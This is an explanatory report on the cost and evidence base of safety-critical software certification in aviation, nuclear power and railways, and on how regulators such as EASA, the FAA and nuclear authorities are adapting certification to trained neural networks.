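*Functional Safety*, a guide by the Swiss engineering firm Solcept, gives rules of thumb for how much code one person can produce per day at each software level. The last column of this table converts them into the effort for a 100,000-line program, assuming 220 working days a year.

| Software level | Lines per person per day | Person-years for 100,000 lines |
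|---|---|---|
| A | 3 to 12 | 38 to 152 |
| B | 8 to 20 | 23 to 57 |
| C | 15 to 40 | 11 to 30 |
| D | 25 to 64 | 7 to 18 |

The rates probably come from an estimate by the avionics maker Rockwell Collins for future aircraft radios. Solcept warns that this estimate relied on industry averages of unknown origin.

At least one measured project fits the table. A team in Brazil and the United States spent 270,560 hours writing about 170,000 lines of level A software for a fly-by-wire aircraft, or five lines per person per eight-hour day. The planners expected the work to take about 31 months, but it took 54. Staffing peaked at 55 people during verification, which accounts for 43 of the 71 level A objectives.

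Estimates of how much of this cost is due to certification vary widely. In Electronic Design's *DO-178B*, Vance Hilderman, an executive at a software supplier, said newcomers expected the standard to add 50% to 100% to development costs, while experienced suppliers put the figure at 20%. Solcept estimates that developing software at levels A and B costs seven times as much as ordinary product development.

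These figures conflict less than they seem to because they use different baselines. A company that already writes down its requirements, reviews its code and tests it thoroughly pays only for the extra rigour and paperwork. Solcept estimates that such a company already spends three times as much as ordinary development costs, so moving to level A or B would multiply its costs by about 2.3.

Even the cost of moving between levels is uncertain. According to Solcept, level B is about 1.5 times as expensive as level D by Hilderman's percentages, and 2.2 times by Rockwell Collins's. The rates in the table imply a factor of about three. Some of the cost difference between levels is unrelated to the rules, because flight control software is harder to write than a maintenance log under any standard.

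Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?* reports that Rockwell Collins had, for the first time, spent more on certification than on product development. The magazine attributes the increase to the difficulty of getting approval in several countries and to more integrated and connected cockpits, so the comparison does not measure the cost of DO-178C alone.

### Replacing reactor protection systems

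Two American nuclear plants provide the best public record of what it costs to replace old protection equipment with computers.

Duke Energy approved a digital upgrade for its three Oconee reactors in South Carolina in 2003. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Duke applied to the NRC in 2006 but withdrew the application because its supplier, Areva, had not finished designing the software and the regulator wanted to review the final documents. Duke applied again in January 2008. The review involved 142 document submissions, 16 supplements to the application and four audits, two of them at Areva's test site in Germany. The NRC approved the upgrade in January 2010.

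The magazine blames the length of the review mainly on the applicant. Duke and Areva had departed from long-established guidance without giving the NRC enough information to judge their alternatives. For example, Areva proposed verifying the software with a simulation tool that the NRC had never reviewed. Areva had also changed its computer platform since the NRC approved it for general use in 2000, so reviewers had to examine ten years of changes. But the NRC had never reviewed a complete digital protection system, and it was still issuing new guidance while Duke prepared its documents.

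Idaho National Laboratory's *Business Case Analysis for Digital Safety-Related Instrumentation & Control System Modernizations* (2020) describes a safety-system upgrade at an American plant that took more than ten years and cost over $200 million, far more than planned. The experience deterred other owners. The laboratory does not name the plant, but the description fits Oconee.

The next attempt on this scale was at Limerick, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania. *Safety-Related Instrumentation and Control Pilot Upgrade* (Hunton, England and colleagues, 2023) describes how the plant's owner, Constellation, planned to use a streamlined review. Constellation sent the NRC its analysis of common-cause failures seven months before applying. It hoped this would help the NRC finish the main review in under 17 months, but the review took 39 months.

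| | Oconee | Limerick |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors | 3 | 2 |
| Owner approves the project or its first design phase | 2003 | December 2020 |
| Successful application | January 2008 | September 2022 |
| NRC approval | January 2010 | January 2026 |
| Planned installation, at the time of the sources | 2011 to 2013 | April 2025 and April 2026, then later outages |
| Cost of the whole project | probably over $200 million | $167 million |

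The Oconee installation dates come from *Implementation Phase of the Digital I&C Upgrade to Oconee Nuclear Station*, a presentation by a Duke manager (Ray, 2011). The American Nuclear Society confirms that the first reactor received its new system in spring 2011. Constellation (2026) announced the Limerick cost. Both totals include equipment and installation, so software assurance accounts for only part of them.

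The NRC says reviews are slow because applications have tended not to fit its streamlined process, which it designed for projects that replace one safety system with one digital equivalent and submit all the information at once. Limerick's application did neither, since Constellation wanted to combine several safety systems on one platform and redesign the control room, and it planned to send some equipment test reports 14 to 16 months after applying.

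Delay also costs money. EPRI Journal's *What's the Best Way to Modernize a Nuclear Plant?* cites an Idaho National Laboratory estimate that a large digital upgrade has a net present value of $50 million to $70 million. At a 7% discount rate, a two-year delay would reduce that value by about 13%, or $6 million to $9 million. Constellation (2024) expected its own upgrade to save about 6,000 hours of work a year and the cost of keeping spare parts for old equipment.

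### How long does a proof take?

Published measurements of the effort formal methods require are rare, and few come from nuclear projects. *Extending the State of the Art for the use of Formal Methods* (O'Halloran, Moffat and colleagues, 2025) reports how many hours professional engineers spent using commercial tools on a control system. The engineers worked on a problem posed by Jean-Raymond Abrial, the inventor of the B method, so the results are a better guide to the method than to the effort a full protection system would require.

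Andy German estimated that one person can prove about five lines of military aircraft software a day. At that rate, proving the 100,000 unique lines of Sizewell B's protection software would take about 90 person-years. The fly-by-wire team produced finished level A code, including all its tests and documents, at the same rate, so adding proof afterwards could double the work of producing a program. Developers who plan for proof from the start can offset some of that work by dropping other tests, as the developers of Line 14 of the Paris Metro did.

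### On the railways, most of the money goes on equipment

Positive train control is an American system that automatically stops a train before it passes a red signal or takes a curve too fast. Congress required it in 2008, after a collision in Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people. The original deadline was the end of 2015, but railways finished installing it on about 57,500 miles of track in December 2020.

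In 2010 the Federal Railroad Administration estimated the cost over 20 years at about $9.5 billion in present value. This included $5.5 billion for maintenance, $2.4 billion for equipment beside the track and $1.4 billion for equipment on trains. Central offices and development, including software, came to about $260 million, or less than 3%. Suppliers probably recovered some of their software costs through equipment prices, so software's true share may be higher, but software assurance cannot account for most of the total.

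It does not explain most of the delay either. Railways had to obtain radio frequencies and get federal clearance for thousands of antenna poles, and all depended on the same few suppliers. Meanwhile, people died in accidents the system would have prevented. In May 2015, an Amtrak train entered a 50 mph curve in Philadelphia at 106 mph and derailed, killing eight.

Europe has moved more slowly with its own system, ETCS. The European Court of Auditors found in 2017 that only 8% of the main corridors had it. The auditors attributed this largely to the expense and to individual railways having little financial reason to invest.

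### Capability given up

The loss from features that nobody builds is harder to estimate. For years, avionics suppliers used multi-core processors with all but one core switched off, but the loss depends on how much of the idle capacity they could safely have used. No airliner has an adaptive flight controller, so there is no airline service data to show how many accidents one might have prevented.

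Limerick is a small, well-documented example. The plant had permission to set some repair deadlines by calculating the risk, which can let a reactor run longer while technicians fix a fault. Hunton and colleagues explain that Constellation gave up this flexibility for the instruments affected by the upgrade, because the calculation needed design details that would not be ready in time, and waiting for them would have delayed the review. Constellation planned to apply separately to get the flexibility back.

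Hunton and colleagues also describe a "structural inertia" in the nuclear industry. Limerick's engineers and operators at first tended to specify digital equipment that did exactly what the old equipment did, even though the project was meant to use the new technology to reduce costs. The industry's procedures favour repairs and like-for-like replacements, so engineers may never ask for a new capability, even if no regulator has forbidden it.

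### Leaving approved software alone

Wölfl, Siegmund and colleagues, who worked on the avionics of the NH90 military helicopter, report that the legally required qualification process accounted for most of the development effort and cost. When even a small change means repeating much of that process, a manufacturer has good reason to make changes in batches.

A simple model shows the effect. Suppose that approving a new release costs F, however small the change, and that the annual cost of not having the latest improvements grows by g each year. If the manufacturer issues a release every T years, its average annual cost is

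F/T + gT/2

which is lowest when T = √(2F/g). If F is $2 million and g is $250,000, the best interval is four years. Cutting the cost of approval to $500,000 would shorten it to two. If the improvements include safety fixes, expensive approval leaves known faults in service for longer, even when everybody involved behaves sensibly.

There is also a good argument for caution, because a change can introduce a fault. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 suddenly pitched down on its way from Cancún to Newark, and at least 15 people went to hospital after it landed. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one of the flight control computers, and it traced the vulnerability to a recent version of the software. On 28 November it told airlines to correct about 6,000 aircraft before their next normal flights. Most needed only the previous version reloaded, which took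 a few hours, though some older aircraft needed new hardware. The repair was quick because an approved older version already existed, and by 1 December fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix.

### Safety lost while waiting

Delay also reduces safety when it keeps worse equipment in use. At Limerick, a back-up system that acts if the control rods fail to shut down the reactor had a history of problems. Hunton and colleagues report that one of its automatic functions had disrupted the plant's operation and could make the water level harder to control in such an emergency. Constellation decided to remove the function as part of the upgrade, so any delay to the project left a known weakness in place for longer.

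According to Power Magazine, Oconee's digital system reduced the risk of emergency equipment starting by accident, which had happened before. The manufacturers had also begun withdrawing support for the original equipment. When the NRC (2026) approved the Limerick upgrade, it acknowledged that much of the American fleet still relied on analogue controls.

Faster approval would not necessarily have made the plants safer overall. The old systems had decades of operating experience, and a hasty digital replacement might have had a serious common-cause fault. While the NRC was examining Limerick's analysis of such faults, Westinghouse, the supplier, found an error in it and submitted a corrected version. In 1997 the National Research Council recommended that the NRC distinguish major safety modifications from minor ones, to reduce delay without weakening every review.

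The FAA has sometimes decided that its requirements were keeping useful equipment out of aircraft. An angle-of-attack indicator can warn a pilot that the wing is close to stalling, but certified ones were too expensive for many owners of small aircraft. In 2014 the agency simplified approval for indicators that do not connect to essential systems. Such an indicator could still mislead a pilot, but the FAA judged that more pilots would benefit from having one.

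### Has certified software ever caused a crash?

Levy and Perl repeat the common industry claim that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178. The claim may well be true as worded, but much depends on what "crashed" and "failure" mean.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the hardest case for safety certification. Boeing added a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the angle of attack appeared too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings activated it repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise the nose. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

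The software met its requirements. In its safety assessment, Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds, so it did not treat an unwanted activation as catastrophic. A team could have met every DO-178C objective and still delivered the same dangerous function. The revised version compares readings from two sensors and activates only once each time they indicate a high angle of attack. Regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months in the United States and longer in some other countries.

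An accident in Warsaw in 1993 followed the same pattern. A Lufthansa A320 landed on a wet runway with a tailwind, touching down on its right wheels first. The software extended the ground spoilers only when both main landing gears carried enough weight or the wheels were spinning fast enough, and neither happened for about nine seconds. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. Investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions but also listed the design of the braking systems as a factor. A rule that accepted weight on either gear would have extended the spoilers sooner, but it could also have extended them more easily during a bounced landing.

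The software was more directly at fault on Qantas Flight 72, though nobody died. In October 2008, one of the A330's three air data units began sending brief false readings. When the flight control computers detected a sudden jump in the angle of attack, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds instead of new readings. If another false reading was present at the end of that time, they could treat it as valid. This happened twice, pushing the nose down in cruise and injuring at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously.

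Australian investigators found no other such event in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. A single event is weak evidence, but it suggests a rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That would be within the limit of about 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous failure, but about 36 times the limit for a catastrophic one.

The engineers had specified the flawed algorithm, so tests written from the specification would not have revealed the flaw. The claim holds despite this case and the 2025 A320 incident because both crews landed safely. It holds despite the 737 MAX accidents only if "failure" excludes software that correctly implements a dangerous requirement. That distinction is no use to passengers, but it shows where the standard is strong, since DO-178C is mainly about implementing requirements correctly and no crash has yet shown that part of the process to be inadequate.

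### Why the record is hard to interpret

The safety record is impressive even if the 737 MAX crashes count against it. Airliners have probably flown well over a billion hours since DO-178B appeared in 1992. The old British limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for accidents caused by aircraft systems would have allowed about 100 crashes in a billion hours. Two crashes caused by errors in software requirements, or even several, would be far below that.

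But a crash usually requires more than a software failure. Aircraft have redundant computers and trained crews, and investigators study each serious incident so that manufacturers can correct the cause before it happens again. Suppose that only a fraction q of dangerous software failures end in a crash. After N hours without a crash, the 95% upper limit on the rate of dangerous failures is about

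3/(qN)

For a billion hours, the limit is 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour if every such failure leads to a crash, but 3 × 10⁻⁷ if crews and back-up systems prevent a crash in 99 out of 100 cases. Qantas Flight 72 and the A330 that stopped just short of the runway's end in Taipei suggest that q, the probability that a failure leads to a crash, is well below one.

A fleet-wide average is also weak evidence about a new design. Boeing had delivered fewer than 400 of the 737 MAX when the second one crashed, and regulators could learn nothing about MCAS from the hundreds of millions of hours that other aircraft had flown safely.

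The safety benefit of these restrictions is hard to measure, mainly because every modern airliner has certified software, so nobody can compare accident rates with those of similar airliners whose programmers used recursion, skipped MC/DC or left unused code in place. Comparing accident rates over time does not help much either, because engines, weather radar, collision warnings and pilot training all improved while the software standards were developing.

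By Airbus's own statistics, airliners whose computers stop the pilot from exceeding safe limits have far fewer loss-of-control accidents than the previous generation. This is good evidence that flight control software can save lives, but it does not show whether the software needed every restriction its developers followed.

### Where is the evidence?

In 2001 John McDermid, a specialist in software safety at the University of York, complained that the standards had too little evidence behind them. Different industries required different techniques for similar risks, and hardly any data showed that a particular technique made failures rarer. He wanted developers to identify how the software could contribute to each hazard, then produce direct evidence that it would not. *The Use of Formal Methods*, a chapter on how to improve a safety standard, similarly finds "no reliably-demonstrated causal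 connection" between a method and the quality of the product, which also depends on how well people carry out the work.

Defenders of the standards reply that the experiment McDermid's criticism seems to require is impossible. No airline would fly passengers on software made with deliberately less care, and accidents are so rare that even a large trial might not reveal a difference. The standards record what experienced engineers learned from mistakes, and the industry that follows them has an excellent safety record. Replacing them with something new would mean taking a risk without evidence. Direct evidence about hazards also depends on identifying and assessing those hazards correctly, and Boeing underestimated the important one on its list for the 737 MAX.

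The reply is a good reason to keep the whole system, but it does little to justify any single rule. Researchers can test many of the rules individually without risking an aircraft. They can plant faults in a program and compare how many each technique finds, or they can trace faults through a project's history, as Boogerd and Moonen did with MISRA C. Developers could also publish which of their checks found which faults, and this would take little effort compared with running the checks.

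It is hard to judge whether the extra rigour of level A is worth its cost. Using the midpoints of the ranges in the table, a program of 100,000 lines needs about 55 more person-years at level A than at level B, which comes to about $14 million at $250,000 per person-year. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million, so a crash that killed 150 people would be a loss of about $2 billion. The extra work is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of one such crash, over the whole life of the software, by at least 0.7 percentage points. German found no significant difference in error rates between level A and level B code, but his averages were far too coarse to detect a benefit that small.

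## What a trained neural network breaks, and the rules being written for it

DO-178C and its counterparts assume that engineers decide how a program should behave and then write it down, but nobody writes down the full behaviour of a trained neural network. The network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results, passes each sum through a simple function, and repeats this layer by layer until it produces an output. A training program adjusts the weights until the outputs match a large set of examples.

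The code that runs a trained network can satisfy most of the older restrictions. It needs only fixed arrays and loops of fixed length, so programmers can write it without recursion or heap allocation. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), a study by aircraft makers, suppliers, the FAA and NASA, lists constant computing time and memory use among the advantages of deep learning. An engineer could quickly check such a program against MISRA C but would learn almost nothing about what it does, because that depends on the weights.

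### Why a requirement does not lead to a weight

Take the ground spoilers again. They may extend only when the crew has armed them (A) and the left (B) or right (C) main landing gear is carrying weight. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network with a single node can make the decision:

extend if 2A + B + C > 2.5

If the crew has armed the spoilers, the sum is 2 with neither gear loaded and 3 with one loaded. Two loaded gears without arming also give only 2. Weights of 3, 2 and 2 with a threshold of 4 would give the same results. The "at least one gear" condition comes from the weights and threshold together, so a reviewer cannot trace it to any single weight. That hardly matters with three inputs, because a tester can try all eight combinations, but an image of 100 by 100 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to test.

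Structural coverage also fails. Suppose training had produced 2A + B + 0.4C > 2.5. The spoilers would stay shut when only the right gear carried weight, and the aircraft in the Warsaw accident touched down on its right wheels first. Two tests, TTF and FTF, make this decision true and false, and because it contains only one condition, they also achieve MC/DC. The rule a programmer would write needs four tests, including TFT, which would have exposed the mistake. Larger networks may contain no decisions at all. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises every node to some degree, so a single test can give 100% coverage.

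A trained network also changes the requirements. US rules say that equipment must perform its intended function under all foreseeable operating conditions. Redman and colleagues note that for a camera system, these may include rain, snow, dust, changes of lighting and worn sensors. Engineers can write "find the runway" as a requirement, but they cannot specify what a runway looks like in pixels, so the training examples have to supply that information. If the examples contain no snow, the effect is much like leaving snow out of the requirements, except that reviewers cannot find the gap by reading the requirements document.

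In 2021 SAE International, an American engineering standards body, published *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a statement of concerns from its joint committee with EUROCAE that analyses where existing standards stop working. The committee's later slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), attribute the gap to three assumptions, none of which a trained network fully satisfies: engineers work from knowledge they can express as requirements or models, people can understand and audit the design, and source code traces to functional requirements.

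Some ideas from conventional software certification have rough equivalents in neural networks. Engineers can often prune more than 90% of a trained network with little effect on its performance, and Redman and colleagues compare this to removing dead code. The comparison is loose, because a reviewer can show that dead code serves no requirement, whereas a pruned weight did have some effect. The weights that remain are also no easier to trace than before.

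### A frozen network can be deterministic

A neural network is deterministic once it is frozen, meaning that its weights no longer change. It performs the same multiplications and additions every time, so the same input gives the same output. Bezzecchi and colleagues say such outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. People are therefore wrong about frozen models when they say, as they often do, that neural networks are hard to certify because they are not deterministic. Even *WG-114*, the web page of EUROCAE's working group on AI, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities".

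Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. But the applicant asks for approval of one particular network, not of the training program.

Parallel hardware can also cause small variations, because rounding makes the result depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the processor adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. Engineers can remove this variation by fixing the order.

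The main difficulties are specification and generalisation (performing well on inputs that were not among the training examples). A deterministic network may misread the same snowy runway in the same way every time, which helps engineers investigate the mistake after it happens but not find it in advance.

Both authorities are nevertheless starting with frozen models. Redman and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the first networks in commercial aviation would not learn after entering service. The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt, and initial approvals will cover only learned systems. Freezing the weights avoids most of the problems of adaptive flight controllers, since testers can examine the same weights that will be used in flight.

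A frozen network can't adapt to changes in the world, so one trained on today's airports may do worse when airports install new lighting. Retraining would fix that, but it can change every weight, and the new network has no test record of its own. Redman and colleagues ask how much retraining a change of sensor or network structure should require. A certification rule would also have to settle how much of the evidence for the old network still counts.

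### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA addresses the gap with learning assurance, a set of planned activities that give confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise, and be robust, meaning that small disturbances do not disrupt it.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V that goes down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The draft standard for machine learning, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983, joins two Vs into a W. A team specifies, trains and verifies a model in the design V, then turns that model into aircraft software and verifies it again in the implementation V.

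One of the examples in EASA's concept paper, a camera system that guides an aircraft to the runway, illustrates the work involved. The figures here are invented.

The team first states the operational design domain, the range of conditions the system is meant to work in. It then writes requirements for the data. If the domain has four kinds of lighting, four kinds of weather, five runway surfaces and ten distances, there are 800 combinations, and 100 images of each makes 80,000 images. Adding one more factor with five values raises the total to 400,000. Someone must also check that the labels match the images, and keep separate sets for training, for choosing between models, and for the final test. If images from one landing end up in both the training set and the test set, the test results will overstate how well the system performs.

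During training, the team records the data, settings and tools used for each version of the model so that an engineer can investigate errors later. These records provide a kind of traceability from a model to its data, but they don't link individual weights to requirements.

Developers verify the model with the independent test set and with noisy and unusual inputs. EASA also wants explainability, meaning information that helps people understand how the system produces its results. Engineers need it to investigate faults, and pilots need a simpler form they can use in flight. One method is a heat map showing which parts of an image influenced the output most. It can reveal that a network relied on the grass beside the runway, but it cannot show that the network will never do so.

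### Does the deployed model behave as the trained one did?

Developers train networks on powerful machines, using software that would not meet an aviation standard. The aircraft's computer may store numbers with fewer bits, use different instructions and do the calculations in a different order. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that such changes can introduce subtle discrepancies, and a slight difference in an output could matter when that output is near a limit.

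Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, describe how to control this. Between the two Vs, the team writes an exact description of the model, listing each operation and how the operations connect. Programmers implement that description and compare the result with the trained model. For any test input,

error of deployed model ≤ error of trained model + difference between the two models

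If the requirement allows an error of 5 metres and the trained model's worst error in the tests is 4.2 metres, the deployed model's output may differ from the trained model's by up to 0.8 metres. If the trained model's worst error is already 5 metres, the deployed model must reproduce its output exactly.

The simplest description is pure mathematics. More detailed ones also fix the number format, then the order of every operation, and finally how each operation uses the hardware. More detail leaves less room for differences but takes more work. Valot and colleagues tried the method on several industrial networks and found that the deployed versions could keep the required properties even with less precise numbers.

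This is one of the more convincing parts of the new process, because it turns a vague worry into a measurable difference. But the team measures that difference only on a set of test inputs, so the two models might differ by more on other inputs unless an analyst also bounds the rounding errors.

### How much data would a guarantee need?

EASA asks for quantifiable limits on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than on its training data. Statistical learning theory provides such limits, called generalisation bounds. One of the simplest applies to a network with W weights of b bits each, trained on n independent examples. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

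true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((bW ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here is the last term for a small network of 10,000 weights, with 32 bits per weight and 99% confidence:

| Training examples | Largest possible gap between training and true error rates |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 33 percentage points |
| 100 million | 3.3 percentage points |
| 1.1 billion | 1 percentage point |

A network with a million weights, still small by modern standards, would need about 111 billion examples for the same one-point guarantee. The bound is so loose because it covers every setting of the weights, including settings that training would never produce. Tighter bounds exist, but they require more assumptions or more analysis of the particular network.

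If the team freezes the network and then tests it on a fresh test set, its size no longer matters and the term bW ln 2 disappears. About 23,000 independent tests are enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point, almost 50,000 times fewer than before. If the team uses the same test set to choose the best of 1,000 networks, it needs about 58,000 tests.

Both methods arrive at these seemingly manageable numbers by assuming that the examples are independent and resemble what the system will meet in service. An hour of video at 30 frames a second gives 108,000 images, but they are far from independent because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. An average error rate can also hide a dangerous weakness. If one landing in a thousand takes place in snow and the network fails on every one of them, its error rate could still be only 0.1%.

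Lower failure rates take more testing to demonstrate. The FAA's guidance pairs level C with a limit of about 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, which would take 460,000 failure-free hours to demonstrate with 99% confidence. A fleet of 150 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could record nearly that many in one year. To demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the same fleet would need about 10,000 years. This is a good practical reason not to go beyond level C yet.

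The EU's Horizon Europe programme funded MLEAP, a two-year research project managed by EASA. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the project's aim as finding concrete means of compliance for learning assurance. Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis studied ways to assess generalisation, the completeness of data and robustness. Their methods can make a test more informative, but a developer still has to argue that the chosen data represent the conditions in service.

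### General rules in Europe, single applications in America

EASA began with general guidance, a concept paper on machine learning that reached Issue 2 in March 2024. The 283-page paper is detailed, but EASA describes it as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. EASA can apply those objectives to individual projects until formal rules exist.

The agency sorts AI into three levels by how much it leaves to people. These are separate from the software levels A to E. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI cooperates with people and may act automatically under their oversight, and Level 3 AI works with little or no real-time human intervention. Issue 2 covers only Levels 1 and 2.

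On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed regulation on AI in aviation. EASA says it responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

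On 3 June 2026 EASA proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, and it took comments until 12 August. Issue 3 extends the guidance to Level 3 systems, to symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit rules) and to reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards). The proposal is guidance under discussion, so its wider scope does not mean that EASA is ready to approve such systems. Some of it concerns aircraft with nobody on board to correct a mistake.

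The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. It applies existing processes where they work and settles the remaining questions in an issue paper, which records how one applicant will show compliance.

| | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Order of work | General objectives first, then approvals | Individual projects first, then general standards |
| Main documents | Concept papers and NPA 2025-07 | 2024 roadmap and issue papers |
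| First systems | Trained before use, from examples with known answers | Trained before use and then left unchanged |
| Criticality at first | No machine learning at level A or B | Low-risk functions, such as advice at level D |
| Main emphasis | The data and the learning process as well as the model | Measured properties of the finished model |

Both agencies want a stated operating domain, controlled data and a frozen model. They differ mainly in order: EASA writes general rules before it has approved any systems, while the FAA first agrees requirements with individual companies. EASA's method tells applicants earlier what to expect, but it may ask for evidence that nobody can produce, and its request for generalisation bounds comes close to that. The FAA's method is more likely to produce workable requirements, but an agreement with one company gives less help to the next.

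### Collins's cruise-level adviser

The best-documented American case is a Collins Aerospace function that suggests the best cruising altitude to the pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe how a compact neural network replaced an algorithm that needed much more computation. The software is level D because the pilot can ignore a bad suggestion.

Collins gave the FAA a paper describing the network and its operating domain, the data and training, and test results showing that the model met its requirements. The two then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an issue paper that applies to several of its equipment standards. The network had to meet the full level of rigour even though it was only a small part of a larger system.

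It was a sensible choice for a trial because a conventional algorithm already existed, so Collins could presumably calculate the right answer for as many examples as it wanted. No such formula exists for recognising a runway, which makes the quality of the labels and the range of the images much harder to establish. The case is therefore good evidence that an authority and a company can agree on what to submit, but weak evidence about harder tasks.

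Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that new machine learning algorithms "can be certified under existing processes". They document an agreed method but no approved product, and they expected EASA to grant its first formal approvals by the end of 2025. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) listed its guidance, its proposed regulation and its research, and said that industry was exploring AI assistance for aircrew. It named no approved network, although an approval may have gone unannounced.

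### The joint standard is late

ED-324/ARP6983 is supposed to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software, giving both authorities one standard to accept. The committee began work in 2019. Its first ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more that August. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's annual report from that month (2026) still listed the standard as under development. In late October the working group's page listed it as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026, so it was probably still unpublished in early December.

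The drafts cover only frozen models trained on examples with known answers, and only up to level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee could not agree on initial guidance for levels A and B. A later issue should cover more techniques, and EUROCAE plans a report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

The delay matters most to EASA, which wants to use the standard in its own rulemaking. The FAA objects to the content. It thinks the draft concentrates too much on how developers make a model and too little on the finished model. The agency has named six things it wants applicants to specify and measure:

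- how closely the outputs match the expected ones in the data
- how the model behaves inside and outside its operating domain
- the expected error when the model makes predictions
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how much an output changes when an input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

DO-178C also judges software largely by how people developed it, so the FAA is asking for evidence it has not demanded of ordinary programs. It has good reason to, because reviewers can compare ordinary code with its requirements line by line, but a careful review of a training process reveals little about what the weights do. Running a finished network on a million new inputs takes little compute. But the FAA's measurements depend on the data, and only a controlled process can show that the labels are right and that nobody trained the model on the test set. A standard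 is therefore stronger if it requires both measurements of the finished network and evidence about how people developed it.

Manufacturers are more worried about having to satisfy two authorities separately. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, warn that duplicated certification could make machine learning too expensive to use in aircraft. They ask the agencies to run joint pilot projects and to accept each other's findings under the existing US–EU safety agreement. They have an interest in the outcome, since their employers would save money, but the complaint is reasonable where the agencies would be checking the same property in different formats. It is weaker where the agencies disagree about what counts as evidence, because there is so little experience with these systems that a second agency may find something the first one missed.

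### Nuclear regulators rely on what surrounds the network

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), keeps the industry's preference for simplicity. It says designers should use the simplest suitable technology, which may not be AI, and that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component".

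Taken literally, that claim is too strong. The calculation for testing a shutdown system also applies to a frozen network, provided the test demands are independent and resemble real ones. But nobody has a general method for showing that the test demands are representative, or for predicting failures in conditions missing from the data. Ordinary software has the same problem to a lesser degree, because reviewers can read the program for evidence about untested cases.

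The regulators' solution is to get safety from the architecture of the whole system. Suppose a network adjusts the speed of a pump, and simple conventional logic keeps the speed between 95% and 100%. If engineers have shown that every speed in that range is safe, a wrong speed setting from the network cannot cause harm. They would still have to consider whether constant changes within the range could wear out the pump. And where the network must recognise a danger, as in a protection system, limiting its output will not help it detect dangers it misses.

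This is the idea behind the run-time monitors used with adaptive controllers. Redman and colleagues also thought such monitors could keep networks in aircraft safe, if they could detect and stop bad outputs in time. EASA and the FAA do not lower the rigour required of a network just because it sits inside a larger system, so an applicant would have to show that the monitor makes the network's errors less serious.

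A person is often the proposed safeguard, but the nuclear regulators warn that operators may stop checking a system that is usually right. In their example of indirect harm, an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a turbine might cause more turbine trips, which would make the reactor's safety systems act more often. Nobody would normally classify a maintenance planner as a protection system, but its mistakes would reduce the plant's safety margin.

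Later work has been encouraging but limited. The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides, and in October 2024 found them generally sufficient for AI, though some areas might need clarification. In Britain, ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports on trial discussions of two systems that interpret images. ONR found no fundamental reason why either concept would be incompatible with its rules, but it says the report is not a formal regulatory position and that few AI systems are in operational use at nuclear sites. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an international exercise in which participants developed a mock safety case for AI that monitors a plant in real time.

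British nuclear law sets goals and leaves the method to the operator, so an operator can make a safety case for a neural network but may not have the evidence to complete it.

### Obstacle detection on the railways

Railway engineers have been testing machine learning mainly for detecting obstacles on the track. In Germany, the Siemens-led research project safe.trAIn worked from 2022 to 2024 on how to show that a driverless regional train could safely rely on machine learning for this task. Signalling would still keep trains apart, while the neural network would detect obstacles, which drivers now do by eye and no interlocking does.

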